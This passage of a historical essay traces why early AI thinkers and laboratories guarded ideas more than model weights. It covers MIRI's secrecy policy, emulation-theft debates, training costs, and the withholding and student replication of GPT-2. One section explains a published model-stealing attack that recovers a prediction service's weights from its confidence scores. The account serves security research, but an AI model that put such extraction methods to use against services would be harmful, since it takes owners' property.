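*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*)

The chance of having all *k* ideas is *p*ᵏ for the loner and *q*ᵏ for the group. As an invented example, suppose each idea takes 100 researcher-years on average, the race lasts ten years, and the group has ten people. The loner then has a 9.5 per cent chance of getting any one idea, and the group has a 63 per cent chance. If AI needs three ideas, the loner's chance of building it is about 0.09 per cent and the group's is about 25 per cent, so the group is roughly 290 times as likely to succeed.

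If two of the three ideas are public, the group is less than seven times as likely to succeed as the loner. Bostrom used this reasoning to argue that when the last missing piece is an insight, openness raises the chance that a small group captures the future. A spy who brought the loner two of the group's ideas would have the same effect, raising the loner's chance from 0.09 to 9.5 per cent. Ideas are all the spy could usefully steal, because in this model whoever has all three ideas has the AI, with no training cost.

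Bostrom also argued that leaks at the time would matter little if dangerous AI was still a long way off, because anything a laboratory released in 2017 would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. A project could therefore start open and close later, although its early openness would then not be a credible promise to share the results. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to trained models, which go out of date sooner than ideas do. Someone who expected decades of further progress could reasonably have left model security for later.

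### MIRI stops publishing by default

Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, chose secrecy before the final stage. In its *2018 Update* (2018), published that November, Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its researchers' findings internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) describes this as the policy for its research overall.

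The institute was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it would mean to aim a powerful AI at a goal, and Soares did not know whether success would also help people build more powerful AI. He thought that if its discoveries turned out to be like interval arithmetic, the institute should publish them as widely as possible. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound on each result, so the user knows how large the rounding error could be, but it doesn't make computers faster. The discoveries might instead be like probability theory. A programmer can build a system that recognises cats in photographs without thinking much about probability, but the theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning.

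It can take years to find out where an insight leads, so Soares favoured long delays before release. The institute had sometimes behaved this way already. He quoted Anna Salamon, a board member, who recalled the institute anxiously checking that its theory of logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Salamon noted that the work involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

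Fear of misuse was only one reason for the policy. Soares also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that writing them up took time from research. He compared the institute's work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Secrecy also seemed to help the researchers think, because many had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet worked out. They reported brainstorming more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private.

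He expected the policy to make it harder to find and assess new researchers, get useful criticism from outside and persuade donors, and to burden the institute with the extra work of keeping things private. He also admitted that the longer a group holds back a result, the more likely it is that someone else will independently duplicate the work.

MIRI clearly thought ideas were worth guarding, but its policy is weaker evidence than it seems that people ignored weights because they thought ideas were what mattered. In the same post, Soares wrote that humanity didn't need to understand minds to reach AGI. It might get there through enormous amounts of gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, much as evolution produced human brains without understanding them. That process would produce a file of weights. He added that if existing methods were already close to AGI, MIRI's insights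 were less likely to speed anyone up.

So by 2018 the institute most associated with secret insights already accepted that AGI might come from training rather than insight. It guarded ideas because it had ideas to guard and no large trained models of its own. Its policy is therefore weak evidence of what its staff thought Google or OpenAI should keep secret.

### Writers who pictured the mind as a file

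People who wrote about whole brain emulation, by contrast, did picture the valuable mind as something stored on a computer. An emulation is a proposed software copy of one person's brain. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, then run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. They would not need to know how the mind works to copy it, so there would be no secret design to protect, though the scanning methods might be secret.

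Hanson's 2008 post on brain emulation led to an argument about secrecy with Carl Shulman. In Shulman's scenario, a leading country develops emulation in a state project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and scans only able and loyal people. It tests some copies to destruction and regularly restores copies from earlier saved versions so that their values don't drift. A large workforce of fast copies then improves the technology until the country can dominate the world.

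Hanson thought secrets of this kind would leak, as they usually do between human projects. Shulman replied that organisations commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, which might be enough. He thought the atomic project had failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, and that it had kept them better from Nazi Germany. He also warned that releasing the information would give other states the chance to do the same.

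The product in this exchange was a set of files, but the two men still argued about technical know-how. A rival who stole the scans would have skipped choosing, scanning and testing people. Perhaps the two men did not dwell on this because Shulman's emulations were loyal to the country that made them, so a thief might have found them hard to use.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in computing time, but its arrival is more likely to upset the balance between states if computing time is easy to steal, presumably because anyone with an emulation could then run huge numbers of copies on other people's machines.

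Eckersley and Sandberg applied the same test to openness. Developing the technology in the open makes it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make things worse if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively thought that security was achievable, so they recommended open scientific methods and free software. Bostrom's 2017 paper has no comparable condition, although a project can't stay closed for long if anyone can break into its computers. Still, Eckersley and Sandberg were worried about the theft of computing time, and stolen emulations played no part in that argument.

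Hanson (2016) gives the clearest treatment of stolen minds in *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by emulations, or "ems". Anyone with an em and spare hardware can make another em with the same memories and habits. Some ems let anybody copy and run them, much as a company today might release an open-weight model. But most fear "mind-theft", because a thief could torture or enslave the copy, learn its secrets, or profit from what others had invested in it. Hanson thought ems would have many ways to prevent mind-theft, and that it would provoke great moral outrage and attract charitable effort.

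In 2008 the economist counted leaks between projects as a safeguard, but eight years later he described theft as something most members of a future society would dread. Since the same person held both views, a difference in temperament or in knowledge of computer security can't explain the contrast.

But Hanson's ems fear theft mainly because a stolen em would wake up as somebody's prisoner. The thief would gain relatively little. Hanson expected competition to push almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and supporting utilities. If that cost is $1 an hour, an honest employer pays at most about $4, so someone who steals an em and pays it nothing saves at most about $3 an hour, minus the cost of stealing and hiding it. Hanson wrote that low wages would remove most of the profit from keeping slaves.

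Emulation is an imperfect test of whether imagining the product as a copyable file made theft easier to think about. It probably did, and Hanson's book supports that. But an emulation is also a person whom the reader can imagine in a thief's hands, and this alone could account for the concern about theft. Shulman pictured files in 2008, as did Eckersley and Sandberg six years later, but they worried about other kinds of leak and theft. Thinking of a mind as a file seems to have helped people notice the problem, but it wasn't enough.

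### Whether guarding ideas was a mistake

Guarding ideas was reasonable because methods were the scarce input at the time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that five researchers take two years to find a method and cost $300,000 a year each. The discovery costs $3 million, and training a model with the method costs another $100,000. A thief who takes the method saves $3 million. One who takes the trained file saves $3.1 million, but has a single model that will soon be out of date and may not know how to make the next one, so most owners would sensibly guard the method first.

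If a method costs $3 million to develop and the training run costs $60 million, stealing the method saves $3 million, while stealing the trained file saves $63 million. In practice, the cost of research has grown too, and algorithmic secrets remain valuable enough that people still dispute whether they matter more than weights. But it was reasonable to put protecting ideas first when a university group could afford to train almost any model it could think of.

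An idea is also more vulnerable than a file in one respect, because a rival can think of it independently, however good the security, and the secret then loses its value. A rival that wants the equivalent of a large model's weights has to pay for its own training run, since it cannot work them out by thought alone.

The defence explains why people put ideas first, but it doesn't fully explain why so few mentioned files. Keeping a file off the internet is much easier than controlling what researchers say to one another, and a laboratory could have done both. But it had no reason to protect a model that a graduate student could retrain in a week.

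## 2012–2018: models that were small, cheap and given away

AlexNet, the best-known model of these years, is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained it for the 2012 ImageNet contest, which it won by a wide margin. He used two gaming graphics cards. Training took five to six days, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). At four bytes each, AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes, about a third of the capacity of a compact disc.

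If most leading models resembled AlexNet, people had little reason to guard them.

### Sizes and prices

Laboratories rarely say what a model cost to train, so outsiders estimate it. One common, simple method is to multiply the hours of chip time by the price of renting a chip. Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, in 2017. Its larger version trained for three and a half days on eight chips, or 672 chip-hours. Stanford and the research group Epoch AI put the cost at $930, in a table reproduced in Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time*, which implies a rent of about $1.38 per chip-hour. Stanford's estimate a year later was $670, according to Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*.

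Google and Facebook own many of their chips, so the rental price overstates what they pay. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, instead count the value that the hardware loses during training. They estimate that each of Google's own AI chips cost the company about $5,000. Including the rest of the server multiplies that by 1.64, and including the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, for a total of about $10,100. This equipment loses roughly 32 per cent of its value a year as better chips appear, so an hour of training uses up about 37 cents of value per chip, plus some electricity. Renting costs about twice as much on average.

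Training AlexNet took two graphics cards six days. If each card cost $500 and lasted two years, together they lost about $8 in value over that time.

| Model | Year | Task | Weights | File at four bytes a weight | Estimated cost of final training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Sorting photographs | 60 million | 240 MB | about $8 |
| PolyNet | 2016 | Sorting photographs | 92 million | 370 MB | $600 |
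| Transformer (larger version) | 2017 | Translation | 213 million | 850 MB | $670 to $930 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Playing Go | 46 million | 180 MB | $600,000 to $35 million |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | Interpreting text | 340 million | 1.4 GB | $3,300 to $6,900 |

The PolyNet figure and the lowest one for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, come from Epoch AI and are in 2023 dollars. The higher estimate for BERT, a Google language model, appeared on the news site VentureBeat. AlphaGo Zero was made by DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Its weight count is calculated from the published design, which has 39 blocks, each with two main layers of 256 × 256 × 9 weights.

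Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training cost differ by a factor of almost 60. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates $1.5 million and cites outside estimates of $2.8 million and $35 million, the last based on rental prices. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had told *Wired* that the hardware cost as much as $35 million. Epoch's analyst took this to be the price of buying machines that DeepMind then used for other work too, but still thought the training had probably cost at least half that. Cottier and colleagues say their method can be wrong by a factor of five in either direction for models trained on Google's chips.

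The rental price is often the better guide to the value of a stolen model, because a thief without a data centre would have to rent one to train an equal model. The owner's cost matters only if the thief is as well equipped as the owner.

All of these figures leave out salaries and failed attempts. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), by researchers at AI21 Labs, allows for failed attempts by budgeting for two configurations with ten runs each. Those 20 runs would have cost $18,600 for the Transformer and about $66,000 for BERT-Large, using the lower estimate for BERT. Cottier and colleagues put the typical yearly pay of an AI researcher, including shares and overheads, at $330,000, so bribing one to copy BERT-Large might well have cost more than training it 20 times.

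A stolen model would also have gone out of date quickly. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation than Krizhevsky had needed.

### Why people posted weights

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, explained that it was unusual for OpenAI to hold back GPT-2 because the AI community was "usually extremely open about sharing" its trained models.

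The main practical reason for sharing weights was fine-tuning, or training a finished network a little further on a new task. The early layers of an image network learn to detect edges, colours and textures, which are useful for both X-rays and ordinary photographs. A hospital with 2,000 labelled scans, for example, had too few to train a good network from scratch, but it could download one and adapt it in an afternoon. Software packages made this routine. Caffe, from the University of California, Berkeley, had a public "Model Zoo" where researchers posted their weights. Later packages let a programmer load ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 26 million weights, in one line of code.

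Posting weights also let other people check a result. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) cites a survey of 1,500 scientists in which more than 70 per cent had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. Neural networks are especially hard to reproduce because their results can depend on dozens of settings that a paper doesn't mention, but anyone with the weights can test the model the same day. Posting weights also benefits a model's makers, since every group that builds on the model is likely to cite it, and a company known for good models presumably finds it easier to hire.

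Companies still released the weights of some fairly expensive models. In 2018 Facebook trained an image network, ResNeXt-101 32x48d, on a huge collection of photographs from Instagram. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $100,000, more than a hundred times its estimate for PolyNet. Facebook posted the weights the following year. It earned its money from advertising, and a rival would not have taken much of that away by labelling photographs slightly better. Companies were more careful with data. In 2017 Google trained a network on an internal collection of 300 million labelled photographs and published the results, but did not release the photographs.

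Most of these models would have been of little use to a thief. AlexNet can recognise more than a hundred breeds of dog, but it can't write a sentence or make a plan. To profit from it, a thief needed a business that sorted photographs into roughly the categories AlexNet was trained on, and such a business could download a better network for free.

Google had some reason to protect the weights of GNMT, its 2016 translation system. Epoch AI estimates that training it cost $200,000, a large sum at the time, and Google used it in a service with hundreds of millions of users. A competitor could have used a copy immediately. But any company able to run a translation service on that scale could also afford to spend $200,000 training its own model, and Google had published the design. The competitor would have had more trouble getting people to use its service instead of Google's.

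### Rebuilding AlphaGo

DeepMind's Go programs were an exception to the custom of giving models away. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind published the general method but kept the source code and weights private. Tanksley and Wunsch thought the commercial value of the work justified this.

Attempts to rebuild AlphaGo made little progress at first. Tanksley and Wunsch attribute this to a lack of data. AlphaGo had first learned from hundreds of thousands of games between strong players, and outsiders found it hard to get so many. DeepMind removed that obstacle in October 2017 when it described AlphaGo Zero, which starts with random weights and plays against itself. At each turn it searches through possible continuations to find a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network predicts both the move the search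 preferred and the eventual winner, and the improved network plays the next batch of games. After 40 days of this, the program was far stronger than the one that had beaten Lee.

Anyone could now generate the data, so replication was mainly a matter of computing power, and Facebook had a lot of it. Its version, ELF OpenGo, trained on 2,000 graphics chips for two weeks and beat professional players, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Tanksley and Wunsch report a score of 20–0 against top humans. Facebook released the program in May 2018, less than seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Training took 672,000 chip-hours, a thousand times what the Transformer needed. At the same $1.38 an hour, that would have cost about $930,000, but this is only a rough guide because Facebook used its own machines and newer chips.

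Volunteers did the same thing over several years with Leela Zero, an open project whose supporters donated time on their home computers. In its sister project for chess, Leela Chess Zero, each volunteer's computer plays practice games and sends them to a central server. After tens of thousands of games, the server trains a new network, and all the volunteers switch to it if it beats the old one. The chess program beat its first human grandmaster in April 2018, a few months after the project started, and in February 2019 it won a cup against the best conventional chess engines. Its weights are in the public domain.

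Tencent, the Chinese internet company, built a third Go program, PhoenixGo, and published a trained network with it (*Learning to Play*, 2026). KataGo followed in early 2019. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced it, reports that KataGo matched Leela Zero's strength with about a tenth of the computation.

The projects partly depended on one another. ELF's networks and Leela Zero's are interchangeable, and Leela Zero trained at times on data from the stronger ELF networks, which probably sped up its training. The first group to publish a strong network therefore lowered costs for the others. Tanksley and Wunsch thought that if DeepMind had released its code and weights, the cost of replicating its results would have fallen by several orders of magnitude.

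In the autumn of 2017, AlphaGo Zero met most of the conditions that would make a theft worrying. Training it had cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars, DeepMind was well ahead, the weights were secret, and the model was small enough to run on one good computer. A thief with a copy could have skipped the training that took Facebook two weeks and volunteers years. After May 2018, a theft would have saved almost nothing, because anyone could download a superhuman Go program.

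In those seven months, the thief would still have had only a Go program. DeepMind's reward came from winning in public. Tanksley and Wunsch note that Google's market value rose by about 70 per cent in the three years after the match, a gain of over $350 billion. They caution that AlphaGo was not responsible for all of it. It may have been responsible for very little. Nobody could have obtained AlphaGo's share of that gain by copying the file. AlphaGo Zero is a useful test case because it was narrow but not cheap, and its narrowness made theft unattractive.

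### Stealing a model by buying its answers

Security researchers were already writing about "model stealing" in these years, but they usually meant trying to work out a model's parameters from its responses rather than copying its file. In the usual definition, which *Holistic risk assessment of inference attacks in machine learning* (2022) gives, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs.

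The best-known early study is *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) by Florian Tramèr and four colleagues. Amazon and a smaller company, BigML, offered services in which a customer uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and the customer could then send it new inputs and get predictions back. BigML also let customers charge other people for using their models. Many of these models were very simple. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p*. The services returned this probability with each answer, as a confidence score. Reversing the conversion gives

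ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The attacker chooses the inputs and reads the probability, so the only unknowns are the *n* weights and the constant. Each query gives one equation, so *n* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

One of the models Tramèr and his colleagues attacked on Amazon's service recognised handwritten digits in 64-pixel images. Each of the ten digits had its own 64 weights and a constant, so the model had 650 numbers in total. They recovered it with 650 queries in a little over a minute.

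For BigML's decision trees, which sort an input by a series of simple questions about it, the researchers instead changed one feature of an input at a time and watched the confidence score. The score usually showed when the input had ended up in a different part of the tree. When a service returned only an answer, they could still train a copy on the answers, which is much the same idea as distillation, but this worked less well than using the scores.

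The researchers were mainly concerned about commercial harm. A customer who could copy a pay-per-prediction model with 650 queries would have no reason to keep paying for it, and could even set up a competing service. The researchers also warned that a copy might reveal private facts about the people in the training data, or help someone get past a filter by practising on the copy. The most obvious remedy was for the services to return less information with each answer.

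The attacker here is a paying customer, not an intelligence agency copying a file from a server. Hiding the confidence scores would not stop a dishonest employee from copying the weights to a memory stick. The equation method also doesn't scale to large models. One query per weight is practical for 650 weights, but BERT-Large would need 340 million queries, and the equations of a deep network are much harder to solve.

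Still, Tramèr's study is evidence that some people before 2020 saw a trained model as property worth stealing when it earned money with each use. Enough work followed for a survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022). The concern doesn't seem to have spread far among people who wrote about AGI. Bostrom's paper on openness, which appeared the year after Tramèr's study, leaves out theft by outsiders.

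### Laboratories and theorists

The small size and low cost of models explain laboratories' behavior well. Laboratories gave away models that cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, so they had no reason to guard the weights. This explanation also fits the exceptions reasonably well, since the weights that companies kept, such as AlphaGo's, were expensive or commercially important. It fits Facebook's $100,000 image network less well, which suggests that habit and the business model mattered as well as the price.

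Training costs didn't climb steadily. In Epoch AI's 2023 estimates, AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, remained the most expensive training run for about four years. Epoch AI's later figures shorten that to about two, since OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, cost an estimated $4 million in 2019. Worry about theft didn't jump in 2017, as it would have if price alone drove it, probably because AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

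Low cost explains the theorists' silence on protecting weights much less well. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about systems that did not exist yet, and the price of AlexNet is very weak evidence about the price of a superintelligence. Cheap models could explain their silence only if they also expected the dangerous systems to be cheap. Yudkowsky more or less did, since he thought that a small team with modest computing power might be enough. But that expectation came from his theory of intelligence, which he already held in 2008, before any of the models in this section existed.

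Other people in the same circles expected training to become very expensive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Epoch AI reports that her best guess for the most expensive training run of 2025 was $1 billion. This was a bold guess when the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and it turned out to be fairly good. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $500 million to train. However, Cotra's forecast was about dates, so it was not an obvious place to discuss the theft of model weights, and it is only limited evidence of how people thought about protecting them.

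Cheap models may also have influenced the theorists indirectly. Anyone who had only ever encountered weights as a free download would not naturally think of them as something to guard, and no famous theft had suggested otherwise. This is plausible but very hard to check, since people don't write down what failed to occur to them. The effect on laboratories is easier to see. A laboratory that publishes every model it trains doesn't need to know which employees can copy the files until it trains one it would rather keep private.

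## 2019: GPT-2 is withheld and then remade

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose largest version could continue a user's opening text for several paragraphs of readable prose, but it withheld the weights. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt the model, and in November it published the weights.

### The announcement

GPT-2 was mostly an enlarged version of GPT, which the same team had published the year before. It had more than ten times the weights and was trained on more than ten times the text. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web pages, but it beat earlier systems on several tests without being trained for them. One was the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to in a deliberately tricky sentence. GPT-2 got 70.7 per cent right, compared with the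 previous record of 63.7 per cent. People score above 92 per cent.

GPT-2's writing was less reliable than its best samples suggested. On topics common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of its samples were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, send spam and fill social media with abuse. People can do all of this by hand, so the worry was about scale. Fine-tuning also made the model easier to direct. After OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, a user could specify the star rating and product category of the review it wrote. OpenAI therefore published a technical paper, the code for generating text and the smallest version of the model, with 124 million weights. It withheld the larger versions, the dataset and the training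 code.

OpenAI described withholding GPT-2 as an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It had written in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2 and publish the result, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss what such systems might do.

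From the start, OpenAI expected that others would eventually replicate GPT-2 and end the secrecy. Its announcement and its May and August updates discuss other people rebuilding the model, but none of them mentions anyone stealing it.

### The objections

Researchers who were used to downloading one another's models disliked the decision. Howard, writing the next day, reported that academics in the field were mostly hostile, believing that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* (2019) lists François Chollet, creator of the software library Keras, among the critics, and notes that outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but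 objected to how OpenAI had done so and to its hinting at dangers without backing them up.

Some people defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could keep progressing only if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released.

Howard was unusual in estimating what it would cost someone to recreate the withheld model. The original GPT had taken a month to train on eight graphics chips, and GPT-2 had ten times as many weights, so he guessed that it would take 80 chips for a month. Amazon rented out servers with eight chips for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten of them would cost roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double the bill. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight chips and a machine to hold them for about $20,000.

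Howard thought the most serious threat was a foreign government trying to sway an election, and a government could easily find $100,000. The secrecy would instead keep out small organisations, including some that might have worked on ways to spot machine-written propaganda. But he also expected that any other organisation would need at least a couple of months to rebuild the model, and he valued that time. Computer security researchers usually give people time to prepare before publishing the details of a software flaw, and he didn't want AI researchers to adopt a looser standard. He concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

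### A larger version every three months

In May OpenAI turned the delay into what it called a staged release, in which it would publish successively larger versions of the model and watch for misuse after each one. MIT Technology Review describes this as a change from OpenAI's original position.

| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version released | File at four bytes a weight | Share of the full model |
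|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 0.5 GB | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 1.4 GB | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 3.1 GB | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 6.2 GB | 100% |

OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions, which it later revised.

Before each stage of the release, OpenAI weighed, among other things, how easily people could generate coherent text with a model of that size, how much legitimate demand there was for it, and how soon someone else would probably publish an equally good one. In May it judged that many others could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so there was little point in withholding it.

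OpenAI also let selected partners study the full model privately, and published some of their findings in an August update. Researchers at Cornell showed people news articles, and 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real ones from the *New York Times*. Software for detecting machine-written text was right a little over 90 per cent of the time, but OpenAI thought it would have to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time to be useful.

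Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by machines, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time. It will catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote, so more than four out of five flags will be false.

Several other developers followed OpenAI's example for a while. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided in May not to release a large GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first withheld the larger versions of Grover, their model for generating and detecting fake news. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, published only a version of its text generator about as large as the models already available. By mid-August nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size, although the chip maker Nvidia had trained one more than five times as large.

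So the staged release gained about six months, partly because people who could have ended it chose not to. OpenAI found it awkward to keep track of them. It explained in a footnote to the August update that discussing replications with other groups required frank talk about private systems, often without knowing whom to approach.

### The students

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. He had never worked with a Transformer or with Google's AI chips. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) describes getting the chips through a Google programme that lends them to researchers. When he told the staff he had run out of computing power, they usually gave him more, which surprised him. His final cluster was more powerful than the one OpenAI had used, and he trained his model on it for about a week. He estimated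 that the project took him 200 hours, and he spent 600 to 800 euros on building the dataset and testing the code.

In June Leahy announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. Three OpenAI researchers had a friendly talk with him for about an hour but didn't change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then persuaded him not to publish, with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a system that really was dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, even mistaken ones.

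His restraint made little practical difference, because the copy was weaker than even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February. He had trained a network of the right size on similar text, with more computing power than OpenAI, and still fell well short of the original. OpenAI had not described all of its training settings, so he had to guess some of them, including how quickly to shrink the adjustments to the weights during training. He also used a different method to calculate the adjustments, because the standard one needed more memory than he had. Any of these differences might account for the result.

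Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did better. They had no experience with language models either, but they started from the training code that Grover's makers had published. They changed the code to match GPT-2's training objective and kept most of Grover's settings. They rebuilt OpenAI's Reddit-based dataset from its description, removing near-duplicates, very short documents, and Wikipedia, because many tests draw on it. They tried several times to get details from OpenAI's researchers, without success.

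*OpenGPT-2*, their account of the project, reports perplexities similar to the original's on most test sets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so similar figures mean the two models were about equally good at the task OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to do. They valued the computing at about $50,000 and noted that slower machines would have been cheaper. In August they published the weights and the dataset. They defended the release by arguing that many others could do the same, and that models like GPT-2 were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

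Both projects used chips from the same Google programme, so they are not quite independent evidence that anyone could rebuild GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, later calculated that OpenAI's own training run would have cost about $43,000 at the prices of the time, based on 32 Google processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each (quoted in Willison, 2026). Leahy's cluster was twice that size, so a week on it would have cost up to $86,000, although Google charged less for the kind of interruptible time he used. A student who had not been lent the chips could not have done what Leahy did for 800 euros.

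The students also relied on other people's published work. OpenAI had published the design and described the data, Grover's makers had supplied the code, and volunteers had collected the Reddit links. Gokaslan and Cohen could remake the expensive weights cheaply because almost everything else was public.

### What a thief would have saved

The saving from theft is L − (T + R). In the spring of 2019, L, the cost of lawfully obtaining a model as good as GPT-2, was about $102,000. That allows $50,000 for computing, another $50,000 for failed attempts, as Howard suggested, and $2,000 for a computer to run the model. R, the cost of running a stolen copy, is the same $2,000. The lawful route took about six months, since Gokaslan and Cohen published their replica in August.

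If the thief bribes a researcher with a typical year's pay, $330,000, and has the file within a month, the thief loses $230,000 ($102,000 − ($330,000 + $2,000)) but gets the model five months sooner.

Few people would have paid $230,000 for a five-month head start with GPT-2. A propaganda office with an election coming up might have, although it could have made do with the free 355-million-parameter version. A hacker who found an unguarded server could have obtained the model for much less, and theft would have saved money for anyone who could manage it for under $100,000. In August, Gokaslan and Cohen's weights became free to download, so L fell to $2,000 and even the cheapest theft could no longer save money.

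OpenAI's review of the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), concluded that "security through obscurity", or relying on outsiders' ignorance, was no longer a valid basis for release decisions. In its November announcement, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It added that it couldn't know about every threat and that motivated people could build such models without its help.

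Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers into tiers by skill and resources, from curious amateurs to state-backed groups. They wrote that OpenAI could not devote much to the state-backed groups. They considered how these groups might misuse language models, for instance in a disinformation campaign, but not how they might steal them. RAND's 2024 ranking of attackers, by contrast, was about theft.

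Leaving theft out was reasonable for GPT-2, because an intelligence service able to break into OpenAI's computers could also afford to train the model, and would have learned more by doing so. The same reasoning would be wrong for a model that only two or three organisations in the world could train.

### How far easy replication explains the neglect

People in 2019 do seem to have believed that models were easy to replicate, as the easy-replication explanation requires. OpenAI wrote in February that others could rebuild GPT-2, Howard estimated the cost the next day, and Gokaslan and Cohen published their model to show that it could be done. They had good evidence for this belief, and it affected what they did.

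But their view was about one particular model. If GPT-2 had needed a hundred times the computation, the training run alone would have cost more than $4 million at the price Karpathy used, and Google seems unlikely to have lent an undergraduate that much computing power. If OpenAI had also kept the design secret, the students would have had nothing to copy. Even with the design, Leahy's first attempt failed, and his was the only one of the two replications that started without working code for a model of this kind and size. GPT-2 was easy to replicate because OpenAI had published the method, other people had filled in most of the gaps, and computing power was cheap or free.

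Easy replication is a much weaker explanation for why people writing about superintelligence neglected theft. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took seriously the possibility that one project would get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. In that case, outsiders could not rebuild the leader's system within months, the way two master's students rebuilt GPT-2 by August. If theorists neglected theft because they thought replication was easy, they must have been thinking of the models that existed at the time, not the ones in their own scenarios.

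The timing also suggests that replication was not the main reason people neglected weight security earlier. They made the replication argument most explicitly in 2019, when OpenAI took the unusual step of withholding a language model, GPT-2. Before that, hardly anyone needed a reason not to protect weights that were free to download. Replication may instead have been an easy answer once someone raised the subject.

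### When publication helps an attacker

In debating GPT-2, OpenAI and its critics borrowed much of their vocabulary from computer security. OpenAI called its delay "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan, one of the critics, compared the delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that the comparison with computer security was misleading. When someone publishes a flaw in a program, the maker can often fix it within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet. Language models and voice generators can be used to exploit people's habits, such as recognising others by their voices. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Nobody can send out a repair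 for that habit, which is useful nearly all the time. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expected publication to help defenders less in AI than in computer security.

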